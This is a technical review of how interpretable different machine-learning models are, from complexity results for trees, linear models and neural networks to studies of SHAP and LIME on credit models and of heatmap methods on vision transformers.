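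The tie on counting makes linear models look worse than they are. If a linear model's weights are whole numbers of modest size, a computer can count exactly in reasonable time. If the weights are very large or finely graded, exact counting is hard, but a computer can still find a good approximation. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for neural networks in general.

These hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers, so they do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. To compare the two, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats part of the input, here the number of changes, as small. They proved that, on the minimum-change question, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for any whole number t of at least 1. For example, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks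 in this sense. The proof covers networks whose weights have limited precision and relies on another unproved assumption about complexity classes. It does not establish whether 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 12-layer networks.

These results also don't rank a convolutional network against a transformer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, put all architectures at least as expressive as a plain feed-forward network into one class. The theory makes finer distinctions among readable models. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that certain explanations are harder to compute for decision sets (unordered collections of if-then rules) than for trees. But a lender might well choose a decision set because its rules look simpler.

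### Explaining the whole model can reverse the order

An auditor may also want to know which features a model depends on across all its decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies the smallest set of features that alone determines every decision, and compares this global question with the local one about a single decision.

| Class of model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest set that settles every decision |
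|---|---|---|
| Linear models | P | coNP-complete |
| Trees | NP-complete | P |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and neural networks, the global question is easier to answer than the question about a single decision. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, and a computer may have to search through them to find the smallest. But a model has only one minimal set of features that determines all its decisions, and a computer can find it by removing unneeded features one at a time, in any order.

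The opposite is true of linear models, because you can't tell from a weight whether its feature ever affects a decision. Suppose three features are worth 4, 6 and 10 points and a fourth is worth 1. With a pass mark of 7, the fourth feature matters to anyone who has 6 points from the others. With a pass mark of 8, it never matters, because no combination of the others adds up to 7. With many features and large weights, checking whether some combination reaches an exact total is a well-known hard problem. This is rarely a problem for ordinary points-based credit scores, because they use small whole numbers and a computer can list every total those can reach.

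These definitions are also strict. A feature that changes one decision in a billion counts as necessary, so the set that settles every decision often includes almost all the features. In the 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues instead considered sets that preserve the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If an auditor measures that probability on a fixed dataset, a computer can find a minimal global set in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, so trees lose their advantage on the global question. Finding a minimal reason for one decision remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even for a tree.

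### Fewer trees help, but fewer linear models do not

Ensembles can be built from linear models as well as from trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied Barceló's four questions and the calculation of Shapley values. All five problems are hard for an ensemble of trees, although four are in P for a single tree. Even trees of a fixed small size produce a hard problem if there are enough of them.

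Limiting the number of trees does let a computer answer every question in polynomial time, except the one about the minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. Each case ends at one end point in every tree, so the computer can go through every combination of end points. Three trees with 8 end points each have 512 combinations, while the number for 100 such trees has 91 digits.

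The same limit does not help with linear models, because an ensemble of two is enough to make the questions hard. Suppose one model accepts totals of at least 1,000, the other accepts totals of at most 1,000, and the ensemble approves only if both accept. The ensemble therefore approves only totals of exactly 1,000, so any question about its approvals again involves the exact-total problem.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. But the benefit disappears quickly, because ten trees with 100 end points each already have 10²⁰ combinations, too many to go through one by one. Their conclusion is also about computing time, and a person may not find ten deep trees any easier to read than a hundred shallow ones.

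### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy in the cases people usually encounter. The town with a central square has seven junctions, so a computer could solve its camera problem by trying all 128 arrangements. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis focuses on the worst case and suggested looking for the properties that make a class of models hard to explain in practice.

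The practical outlook for trees is fairly good. In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a language in which users can specify the explanation they want, and proved that some requests are NP-complete even for a single tree. But they note that tree-based models are often of moderate size, and that researchers have successfully explained them with SAT solvers, programs built for NP-complete problems. Testing whether a proposed explanation meets a given definition takes a fixed number of solver runs. Finding the best explanation takes more runs, but the number grows only polynomially.

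Those guarantees require a fast way to check whether a set of features settles the decision, which trees have but neural networks in general do not. The gap that Barceló and colleagues proved therefore probably matters in practice too, at least for large networks. An auditor could expect a lender with a tree to give the smallest guaranteed reason for each refusal, but a lender with a large network may have to offer an approximation such as LIME, which lacks that guarantee.

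A bigger limitation is that the proofs rank classes of model, while an auditor has to compare particular models. A network with seven inputs can be much easier to analyse than a tree with thousands of tests, even though trees as a class rank as easier to explain.

### Measuring a particular model's complexity

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three measures for tabular models of any family, all of which need only the model's predictions:

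- The number of features used. A computer replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and counts the feature if any prediction changes.
- Interaction strength, which is the share of the variation in predictions that remains after adding up each feature's separate effect. It is 0 if the features do not interact.
- Main-effect complexity, which is the average number of parameters needed to draw each feature's separate effect with straight segments. Features with larger effects get more weight, and a straight line counts as 1.

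The first lender's original linear score uses five features, with an interaction strength of 0 and a main-effect complexity of 1. The second lender's tree uses three features. On the earlier assumption that half of all applicants meet each condition independently, the variance of its decisions is 7/64. Each of the three conditions contributes 1/64 on its own, and interactions contribute the remaining 4/64, so the interaction strength is 4/7, or about 0.57. The tree's main-effect complexity is also 1, since each effect is a single step. The tree is therefore simpler in number of features but more complex in interaction strength, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

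An interaction strength of 0.57 is high. Molnar and colleagues found values from 0.06 to 0.30 for random forests, which are large tree ensembles, on four datasets. By this measure, a tree that anyone can read in a few seconds is more complex than any of those forests. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees. The measures are more useful for models that nobody can read directly. For example, a random forest and a support vector machine that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, had the same error and used the same eight features. The support vector machine had much weaker interactions (0.12 against 0.30) and simpler main effects, so a plot of each feature's effect would describe it better.

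Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, proposed a single number instead. Their "decision complexity" is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction on a new case. They count nodes for a tree, features for a linear model and connections for a neural network:

| Model | Calculation | Decision complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with three levels of tests | 7 tests + 8 end points | 15 |
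| Linear model with 20 features | 20 weights, without the constant | 20 |
| Network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 1 output | 20 × 10 + 10 × 1 connections | 210 |

This ranking depends on the size of the models, although it looks like the usual one. On a census dataset used to predict income, Jo and colleagues found a decision complexity of 5,101 for an ordinary tree and 1,300 for a neural network. On a German credit dataset, the network's was higher, at 2,100 against the tree's 329. Decision complexity therefore does not automatically favour one type of model, which is an advantage over judging models by type.

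The units are harder to defend, because a node in a tree is a yes-or-no question while a connection in a network is a multiplication. Explaining one refusal also takes only 4 of the tree's 15 nodes (three tests and one end point), whereas the linear model uses all 20 weights every time. The count also depends on how someone writes the model down. The network in the table could compute the same score as the linear model and still count as 210. Molnar's measures would be the same for both, because they depend only on the predictions.

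Counts like these have some connection with understanding. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, cite experiments in which people found models harder to interpret as the number of operations rose. But *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), which used similar measures, warns that a model with low values can still be complex. The measures also don't account for what the features mean. If a lender renamed "late payments" as "variable 3", the scores would not change, but an applicant who was refused a loan could no longer tell what to do about it.

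## How well do explanation tools work on different lending models?

Some explanation tools can find the features behind a refusal even in a lending model with hundreds of inputs. Others do well on a logistic regression but little better than chance on more complex models. The main evidence comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by two Stanford professors and FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology. The study applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to the same set of credit models.

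### The data and the models

Blattner and Spiess used records from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, covering about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained the models on roughly half of these people and tested them on the other half. Each person's record had 652 features, such as card balances, late payments and recent applications for credit. The models predicted whether the person would fall seriously behind on a credit card or go bankrupt within two years of opening the new account.

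| Model | Features | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

A logistic regression is a linear model that converts its total into a probability. XGBoost is a program for building boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four of the companies also submitted their own models, including a random forest and two more XGBoost models.

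Blattner and Spiess call the first two models simple and the last two complex. The complex models differ from the logistic regression in both model family and number of features, so either could cause a difference in results. The small neural network helps separate the two effects because it uses the same 44 features as the logistic regression.

### Testing explanations without a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a refusal by a neural network with 652 features, so the researchers needed tests that did not depend on one. They drew 3,000 applicants whom XGBoost gave more than a 10% chance of default, which they treated as the cut-off for refusal. Five companies and four open-source tools then named the four features that had counted most against each applicant. Two tests measured the faithfulness of these lists:

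- Similar applicants: the researchers found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four features really explain the refusal, it should refuse the similar applicant too.
- Improved features: they changed the four features in the applicant's favour, within the range of the data, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell and whether the model would now approve.

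They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen features. In the second test, they also tried the features most closely correlated with the tool's choices, since a tool might pick a feature that is merely correlated with the important one.

| How the tool chose four features | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models |
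|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| At random | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last two. The four SHAP tools in the table beat random features on every model, and also beat the correlated features on the complex models. LIME reversed more refusals than SHAP on the logistic regression, perhaps because LIME fits a linear model and a logistic regression is nearly linear. On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance, and changing the four features it picked raised the predicted risk by one percentage point on average. A lender that checked LIME on an old scorecard and then used it on boosted trees could therefore send applicants reasons that had little to do with their refusals.

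Small choices in how a tool reports its results can also matter. Two other tools used the same SHAP software but ranked features by the size of their values, ignoring the sign. This can put a feature that helped the applicant on the list of reasons for refusal. The complex models approved about 19% of the similar applicants these tools led to, compared with 4% for the tools that used only positive values. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

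These figures do not show whether the logistic regression is easier to explain than the complex models. The SHAP tools did better on the complex models in the first test. In the second, they lowered the predicted risk by more on the logistic regression (7 points against 4) but reversed fewer refusals. The sample also makes the models hard to compare, because XGBoost selected the 3,000 applicants and the logistic regression would have approved some of them from the start. The evidence is stronger for comparing tools on one model than for comparing models.

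The companies' own models are even harder to compare, because each company explained only its own. Improving the four features reversed between 11% and 38% of refusals, but a high figure could result from a good tool or from a model that relies on few features.

### Do different tools give the same reasons?

Two SHAP tools that used positive values shared an average of 2.4 of their four reasons on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models.

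Part of this fall occurs because lists drawn from a larger set of features overlap less by chance. Two lists of four features drawn at random from 44 would share 0.36 features on average, but two drawn from 652 would share only 0.02. Agreement of 1.8 on a complex model is therefore a much larger multiple of the chance level than 2.4 on the logistic regression. An auditor who compares agreement between models should report the chance level for each.

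Blattner and Spiess also argue that most disagreement among faithful tools disappears when related features count as one, for example when one tool lists 30-day late payments and another lists 60-day ones. For refusals, their figures support this only weakly. After they sorted the features into 14 categories, agreement between the SHAP tools on complex models rose only from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. The evidence is stronger for lists of the ten features that matter most to a model overall, where agreement between SHAP tools rose from 2.7 to 8.

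When different models refused the same person, the same tool often gave different reasons. For the SHAP tools in the table, XGBoost and the large neural network had 30% of reasons in common, and XGBoost and the logistic regression had 25%. The logistic regression and the small neural network had only 7% in common, less than the 9% that random lists would have shared, although the two models used the same features and were about equally accurate.

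Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so a tool may be working properly when it gives different reasons for each. If the reasons change after a lender replaces its model, an auditor should not take that as a sign that the new explanations are wrong.

### From reasons to a path to approval

A refused applicant may care more about what to do next than about the reasons for the refusal. In a second task, the companies had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year.

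| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The number of features seems to matter more than the model family. The approval rate fell by 14 points between the logistic regression and a neural network with the same 44 features, and by 39 points between the small network and the large one. In a model with hundreds of features, each one usually has a small effect, so four changes rarely achieve much. One tool got XGBoost to approve 98% of applicants, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person, which is too many to be useful as advice.

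For about a third of applicants, the changes a company suggested also involved none of the features in the four reasons it had given for the refusal. A lender that wants its refusal letters to serve as advice therefore has to calculate the changes separately, and may not find realistic ones.

### The best tool depends on the task

Blattner and Spiess tested the tools on two other tasks that US lenders have to do. One is to check whether a model disadvantages racial or ethnic minorities. Each tool listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between groups, and the researchers reweighted the data so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups. The tool passed if this narrowed the gap in approval rates more than doing the same with a random feature.

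LIME did much better at this than at explaining refusals. Tools based on LIME or permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls, passed 88% of the time, compared with 98% for SHAP. Tools that measured only how features related to race, or left out features one at a time, passed 19% of the time.

But even a correct list of features did not help lenders build fairer models. Dropping the named features hardly reduced the disparities and often made predictions much worse, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had already reported in a workshop paper with the same main title. Automated searches that tried many versions of a model found fairer ones with a smaller loss of accuracy, and did not require an explanation of the disparities first.

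The other job was to identify the ten features that most affect a model overall, which a bank's reviewers might want to know. Of 16 sets of answers from SHAP tools, 14 beat both random and correlated features, and both failures were on XGBoost. Permutation importance did well on the logistic regression, but on each complex model only one of the three tools that used it succeeded.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy summary of the project, concludes that no single tool performed best on every regulatory task and that lenders should choose a tool to suit the model and purpose. A regulator's general approval of SHAP or LIME would therefore be too broad.

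### A SHAP value is not one quantity

Even "SHAP" is too vague a name for a common measure. To calculate what a feature contributes, the software has to run the model without it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill the gap somehow, and the main versions do this differently:

- Kernel SHAP works on any model. It replaces some of the applicant's features with other people's values, runs the model on many such records and fits a linear model to the results. It usually ignores correlations, so it may create a record whose debt and debt-to-income ratio do not fit together.
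- Tree SHAP works only on trees and is much faster. When a test needs a missing feature, the original version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. This takes some account of correlations.
- Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, passes contributions backwards through the layers and compares the applicant with reference records. It is an approximation and also treats features as independent.

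*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) presents the kernel and tree versions of SHAP as two efficient approximations of Shapley values. When features are correlated, however, the two versions can estimate different quantities. In the FinRegLab study, most SHAP tools that ranked features overall used the tree version for XGBoost and the kernel version for the other models, so even the SHAP results there do not all come from the same measure.

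*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the choice between two ways of filling in missing features. An interventional calculation fills them in independently of the known features, while an observational calculation uses people who match the applicant on the known features.

Suppose a score deducts 20 points for high card balances and 10 for a missed payment. Of every ten applicants, five have neither problem, three have only high balances and two have both. The average deduction is 12 points. An applicant with both problems loses 30, which is 18 points more than average, and those 18 points are what needs explaining.

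The interventional calculation compares each deduction with its own average. High balances account for 20 − 10 = 10 points and the missed payment for 10 − 2 = 8, so high balances are the main reason.

In the observational calculation, the points assigned to each fact depend on which fact comes first. The five people with high balances lose 24 points on average, so if the balances come first, they add 12 points and the missed payment then adds 6. In the other order, the missed payment adds all 18, because everyone who missed a payment also has high balances. Averaged over the two orders, balances account for 6 points and the missed payment for 12, so the missed payment becomes the main reason.

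| Calculation | High balances | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, linear score | 10 | 8 |
| Observational, linear score | 6 | 12 |
| Original tree SHAP, tree that tests balances first | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Original tree SHAP, tree that tests missed payments first | 5 | 13 |

Both trees in the table give all ten applicants the same deductions as the linear score. They still produce opposite reasons, because the weights on the branches depend on which test comes first. When only the missed payment is known, the calculation for the first tree gives half the weight to the deduction of 0 on the branch for low balances and half to the deduction of 30. The expected deduction is therefore 15 points, although every real applicant who missed a payment loses 30. Averaging over the order of the features does not remove this dependence on the order of the tests.

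The interventional version seems better for refusal letters. If the lender stopped deducting points for missed payments, the observational version would still attribute half of the remaining gap to them, because missed payments indicate that the applicant has high balances. The letter could then cite a factor the lender did not score, which US rules prohibit. But the interventional version also runs the model on hypothetical applicants who do not exist in reality, such as someone with a missed payment and low balances. This is harmless for a linear score, whereas a neural network's output for such a person could be almost arbitrary.

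One partial remedy is to group related features. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, limit and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) as one block, because changing only one of them would produce an impossible record.

Grouping does not settle whom to compare the applicant with. In their simulation, a boosted tree model refuses someone with a recent serious late payment and 53% card utilisation, and the main reason for that same refusal depends on the comparison group. It is the late payment when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but utilisation when the applicant is compared with people who passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's, and whose utilisation averages 27%.

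SHAP values also depend on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or in log odds. Lenders often use log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Suppose an applicant's log odds could be 0 or 4, with equal probability, depending on a missing feature. Averaging the log odds gives 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities of default, 50% and 98%, and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05. An auditor who wants comparable SHAP values therefore has to use the same method of filling in missing features, the same comparison group and the same scale throughout.

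### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

People who use these tools often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial.

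Almost all of them (24 of 25) thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. The researchers based six measures on these comparisons. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. In the example above, the two calculations for the linear score have perfect feature agreement for the top two features but zero rank agreement, so a report that gave only feature agreement would not show that the main reason had changed.

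Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, from logistic regression to convolutional networks. The methods often disagreed with each other, across model families and types of data. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

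When two explanations disagree, at least one must be incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which to discard. Explanations that agree can still be wrong, because tools can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. If regulators made agreement a condition of passing an audit, lenders could train for it directly. The FinRegLab tests are a better way to choose between explanations, since they check each one against the model's behaviour.

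### Do newer studies confirm the picture?

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared explanation methods for tree-based models on a well-known German credit dataset. All the SHAP versions produced the same top ten features, and the kernel and tree versions ranked seven of them in the same positions. LIME's top ten included only six of these features. The dataset has 20 features in its original form, so two random lists of ten would share five on average. The result fits the earlier finding that SHAP tools agree with one another much more than with LIME, but it does not show which method is more faithful.

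The evidence on LIME's stability is mixed. The same paper rated LIME the most stable method on the German data, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations vary between runs. These may not conflict, because stability and repeatability are different properties. The 2026 paper also found that a random forest and XGBoost predicted credit risk better than every neural network it tested. Lenders may therefore have little reason to use a large neural network, which is harder to explain.

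*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) applied SHAP to a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network, using simulated data unrelated to credit. The explanations for all three models fell into the same four main groups. Only the decision tree's explanations also split into many small clusters, each matching one of the tree's end points. This suggests that different models' explanations can share a broad pattern and still differ for individuals, but the data were far simpler than a credit file.

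None of these papers repeats the FinRegLab tests on a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network with the same credit data, so the 2023 results remain the most direct evidence. Newer work can also test explanations of different models against different references. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compares explanations of a logistic regression with its coefficients and explanations of XGBoost with SHAP values. Both reference explanations add up to the model's output, but the first measures each feature's contribution from zero and the second from an average prediction. Unless the lender has centred the features on their averages, the two can give different reasons even for the same linear model. For the applicant with the five-feature score, measuring from zero would make debt the main reason instead of time in the job.

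## Do explanation methods for images work equally well on every architecture?

Some methods that produce good heatmaps for a convolutional network do no better than random guessing on a transformer, often because the two networks combine information from different parts of an image in different ways. The same heatmaps can also get a nearly perfect score on one test and a mediocre score on another.

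### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The most direct evidence is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They ran eight pretrained networks on the same 1,000 photographs and used 13 methods to explain each network's predicted classes. Six of the methods use gradients, two use class activation maps, two use attention, and three mask parts of the image. One network (ResNet-50) is a CNN. The others are the original vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six later models that change its attention step or combine it with convolution.

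The benchmark covers five properties:

- Faithfulness: does the output change more when the test alters pixels with high scores?
- Localization: does the highest point of the heatmap fall inside a box around the object?
- Stability: how much does the heatmap change after a tiny change to the image?
- Concentration: do a few pixels hold most of the attribution?
- Cost: how long does one heatmap take to compute?

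These are the localization scores for four of the methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

| Network | How it combines parts of the image | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention among all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
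| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced copy of the image | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and transformer layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

A randomly chosen point would score about 0.61 because the objects are mostly large and central. Grad-CAM therefore does worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2, and Grad-CAM++ does so on three of the networks.

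Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by localization on each network, then correlated every pair of rankings to test whether they were similar across networks. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

This average combines very different correlations. The same scores have an average correlation of about 0.63 among the six networks without linear attention, but about zero between those six and the two EfficientViT models. A ranking from a CNN is therefore a fair guide to most of the transformers in the benchmark but useless for the linear-attention models. Those two models share a basic design, so other linear-attention models might behave differently. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the benchmark cannot separate the effects of size and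 architecture.

With eight networks, the statistical tests could confirm only large differences between methods. SmoothGrad had the best average rank for localization, but it was significantly better than only two of the ten other methods that ran on every network.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on linear attention

Grad-CAM suits ResNet-50 because the network's last layers average each feature map over the whole image and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Adding up the maps with the same weights shows how much each position contributed to the score. The original class activation maps required this structure, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) recounts, and Grad-CAM used gradients to extend the idea to other CNNs.

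EfficientViT also ends in a 7 by 7 grid of features, as Swin-B does, so a missing feature map is not the problem. But its linear attention lets every position use information from the whole image, and the resulting features differ less from place to place. On 20 test images, Nishankar and colleagues found that feature strength varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B. Grad-CAM then tends to produce a sharp peak in the wrong place, often in a corner or the background.

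This explanation is plausible but incomplete. ViT-B/16 also lets every patch use information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model, although the researchers had to take the features from an earlier point in the network.

On both EfficientViT models, the highest point of the SmoothGrad map fell inside the box around the object for 92% of images, so the network itself does not seem to be the cause of Grad-CAM's poor results. An auditor who used only Grad-CAM could wrongly conclude that these models do not use the object.

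### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions, and random fluctuations largely cancel out in the average. Grad-CAM++ calculates a separate weight for every position, using a fraction:

weight = A / (2A + B)

A is the second derivative of the class score at that position, and B is the third derivative multiplied by the sum of the feature map. When attention connects every patch to every other, B can include many positive and negative terms and almost cancel 2A. For example, if A is 1 and B is −1.9, the weight is 10. If a little noise moves B to −2.1, the weight becomes −10.

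The stability results fit this account. On 100 images, the median instability score on ViT-B/16 was 2.03 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.24 for Grad-CAM, and one image scored 523 with Grad-CAM++. On MaxViT-S, which also mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ produced a blank map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin-B, where attention stays within small windows, the two methods were equally stable. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the heatmaps, not the fraction itself.

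Another method, VarGrad, adds noise to the image many times and records how much the gradients vary. Its average instability was 73.5 on Swin-B but only 0.86 on PVT-v2, though a handful of extreme images dominate the average. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that the hard edges of Swin's windows cause sudden jumps, but they have not tested this.

### Where attention maps are undefined

Attention-based methods often cannot run at all. Attention rollout and AttnLRP were undefined on seven of the eight networks. Working out rules for the newer kinds of attention could make AttnLRP work on those seven, but rollout would still be undefined because it needs a summary token.

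Rollout was not very informative even on ViT-B/16. The highest point of its heatmap fell inside the box for 64% of images, barely better than chance, compared with 83% for AttnLRP. Rollout was the most stable method in the benchmark, but its maps were almost flat and so would change little from image to image. The method also lacks a theoretical justification, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI.

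### Why gradients mislead on transformers

Plain gradients and integrated gradients performed close to chance on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) had already proposed a reason for such failures and a way to correct them.

Close to any particular image, a classical CNN behaves like a linear function. If you multiply each input by its gradient, and do the same for the constants inside the network, the results add up exactly to the output. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the image, and then the sum goes wrong. Three tiny models with a single input, x = 3, show how:

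| Model | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times x | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| x times x | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| x divided by x | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication counts the input twice, and division makes its contribution disappear. Transformers use multiplication in attention and division in layer normalization. The correction treats one of the two factors as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the right totals of 9 and 1 in the last two rows without changing the model's predictions.

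This correction improved FullGrad+, a method that adds up gradient contributions from every layer. Its average deletion-test score across seven vision transformers rose from 40.6 to 64.2, where higher is better and a random heatmap scored 25.4. The corrected method also beat most methods designed specifically for transformers. When Mehri and colleagues removed parts of the correction on one model, removing the part for layer normalization reduced performance the most.

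The paper describes the improvement as universal, but its tables contain exceptions. For example, the correction lowered the score of one version of Grad-CAM for outlining objects from 60.3 to 46.7 on one transformer, DeiT3. The correction also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the heatmap leaves out how each part of the image affects those weights.

The 2026 benchmark used only standard gradient methods, so its low scores do not prove that gradients cannot explain transformers. If a method fails on a new architecture, an auditor may want to check for a corrected version before drawing conclusions about the model.

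### "Grad-CAM" can mean several things

On a transformer, "Grad-CAM" can refer to more than one calculation, as "SHAP" can for lending models. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on these models. Most of the papers did not fully explain how they had adapted the method.

In a CNN, the final convolutional layer is an obvious source of the feature map used to make a heatmap. Wall and colleagues list six possible sources in a transformer block, including the patch features before the attention step, the attention weights and the block's final output. Each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Attention also mixes information between patches, so deep in the network a patch's features may partly describe other areas of the image. A bright cell in the heatmap therefore doesn't necessarily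 mean that the model relied on that part of the image.

Implementation details can change the scores a lot. Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's average instability on ViT-B/16 as 1.94 with a standard software library and 0.27 with their own minimal version, which they ran on fewer images. *TextCAM* (2025), which adds text to class activation maps, notes that the underlying weights can be less stable on some transformers. Auditors who report only that they used Grad-CAM therefore leave out information that another auditor would need to reproduce the result.

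### How the choice of measure misled

Grad-CAM's perfect localization scores on three of the networks mean only that the heatmap's highest point always fell inside a large box. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each heatmap's total weight that falls on the object's exact outline.

| Network | Grad-CAM, highest point in box | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
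|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Under the stricter measure, Grad-CAM's perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. The two Grad-CAM columns measure different things, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.51 does not mean that the heatmap is half as good. The stricter measure is more useful because it can distinguish good heatmaps from mediocre ones. Grad-CAM does badly on linear attention by both measures.

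Neither metric measures faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water, but that heatmap would score badly on both metrics.

The benchmark's faithfulness measures did not fill this gap. One of them, faithfulness correlation, alters a set of 224 pixels in each of 20 trials, then correlates the changes in the output with the total attribution of the altered pixels. Average scores for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57).

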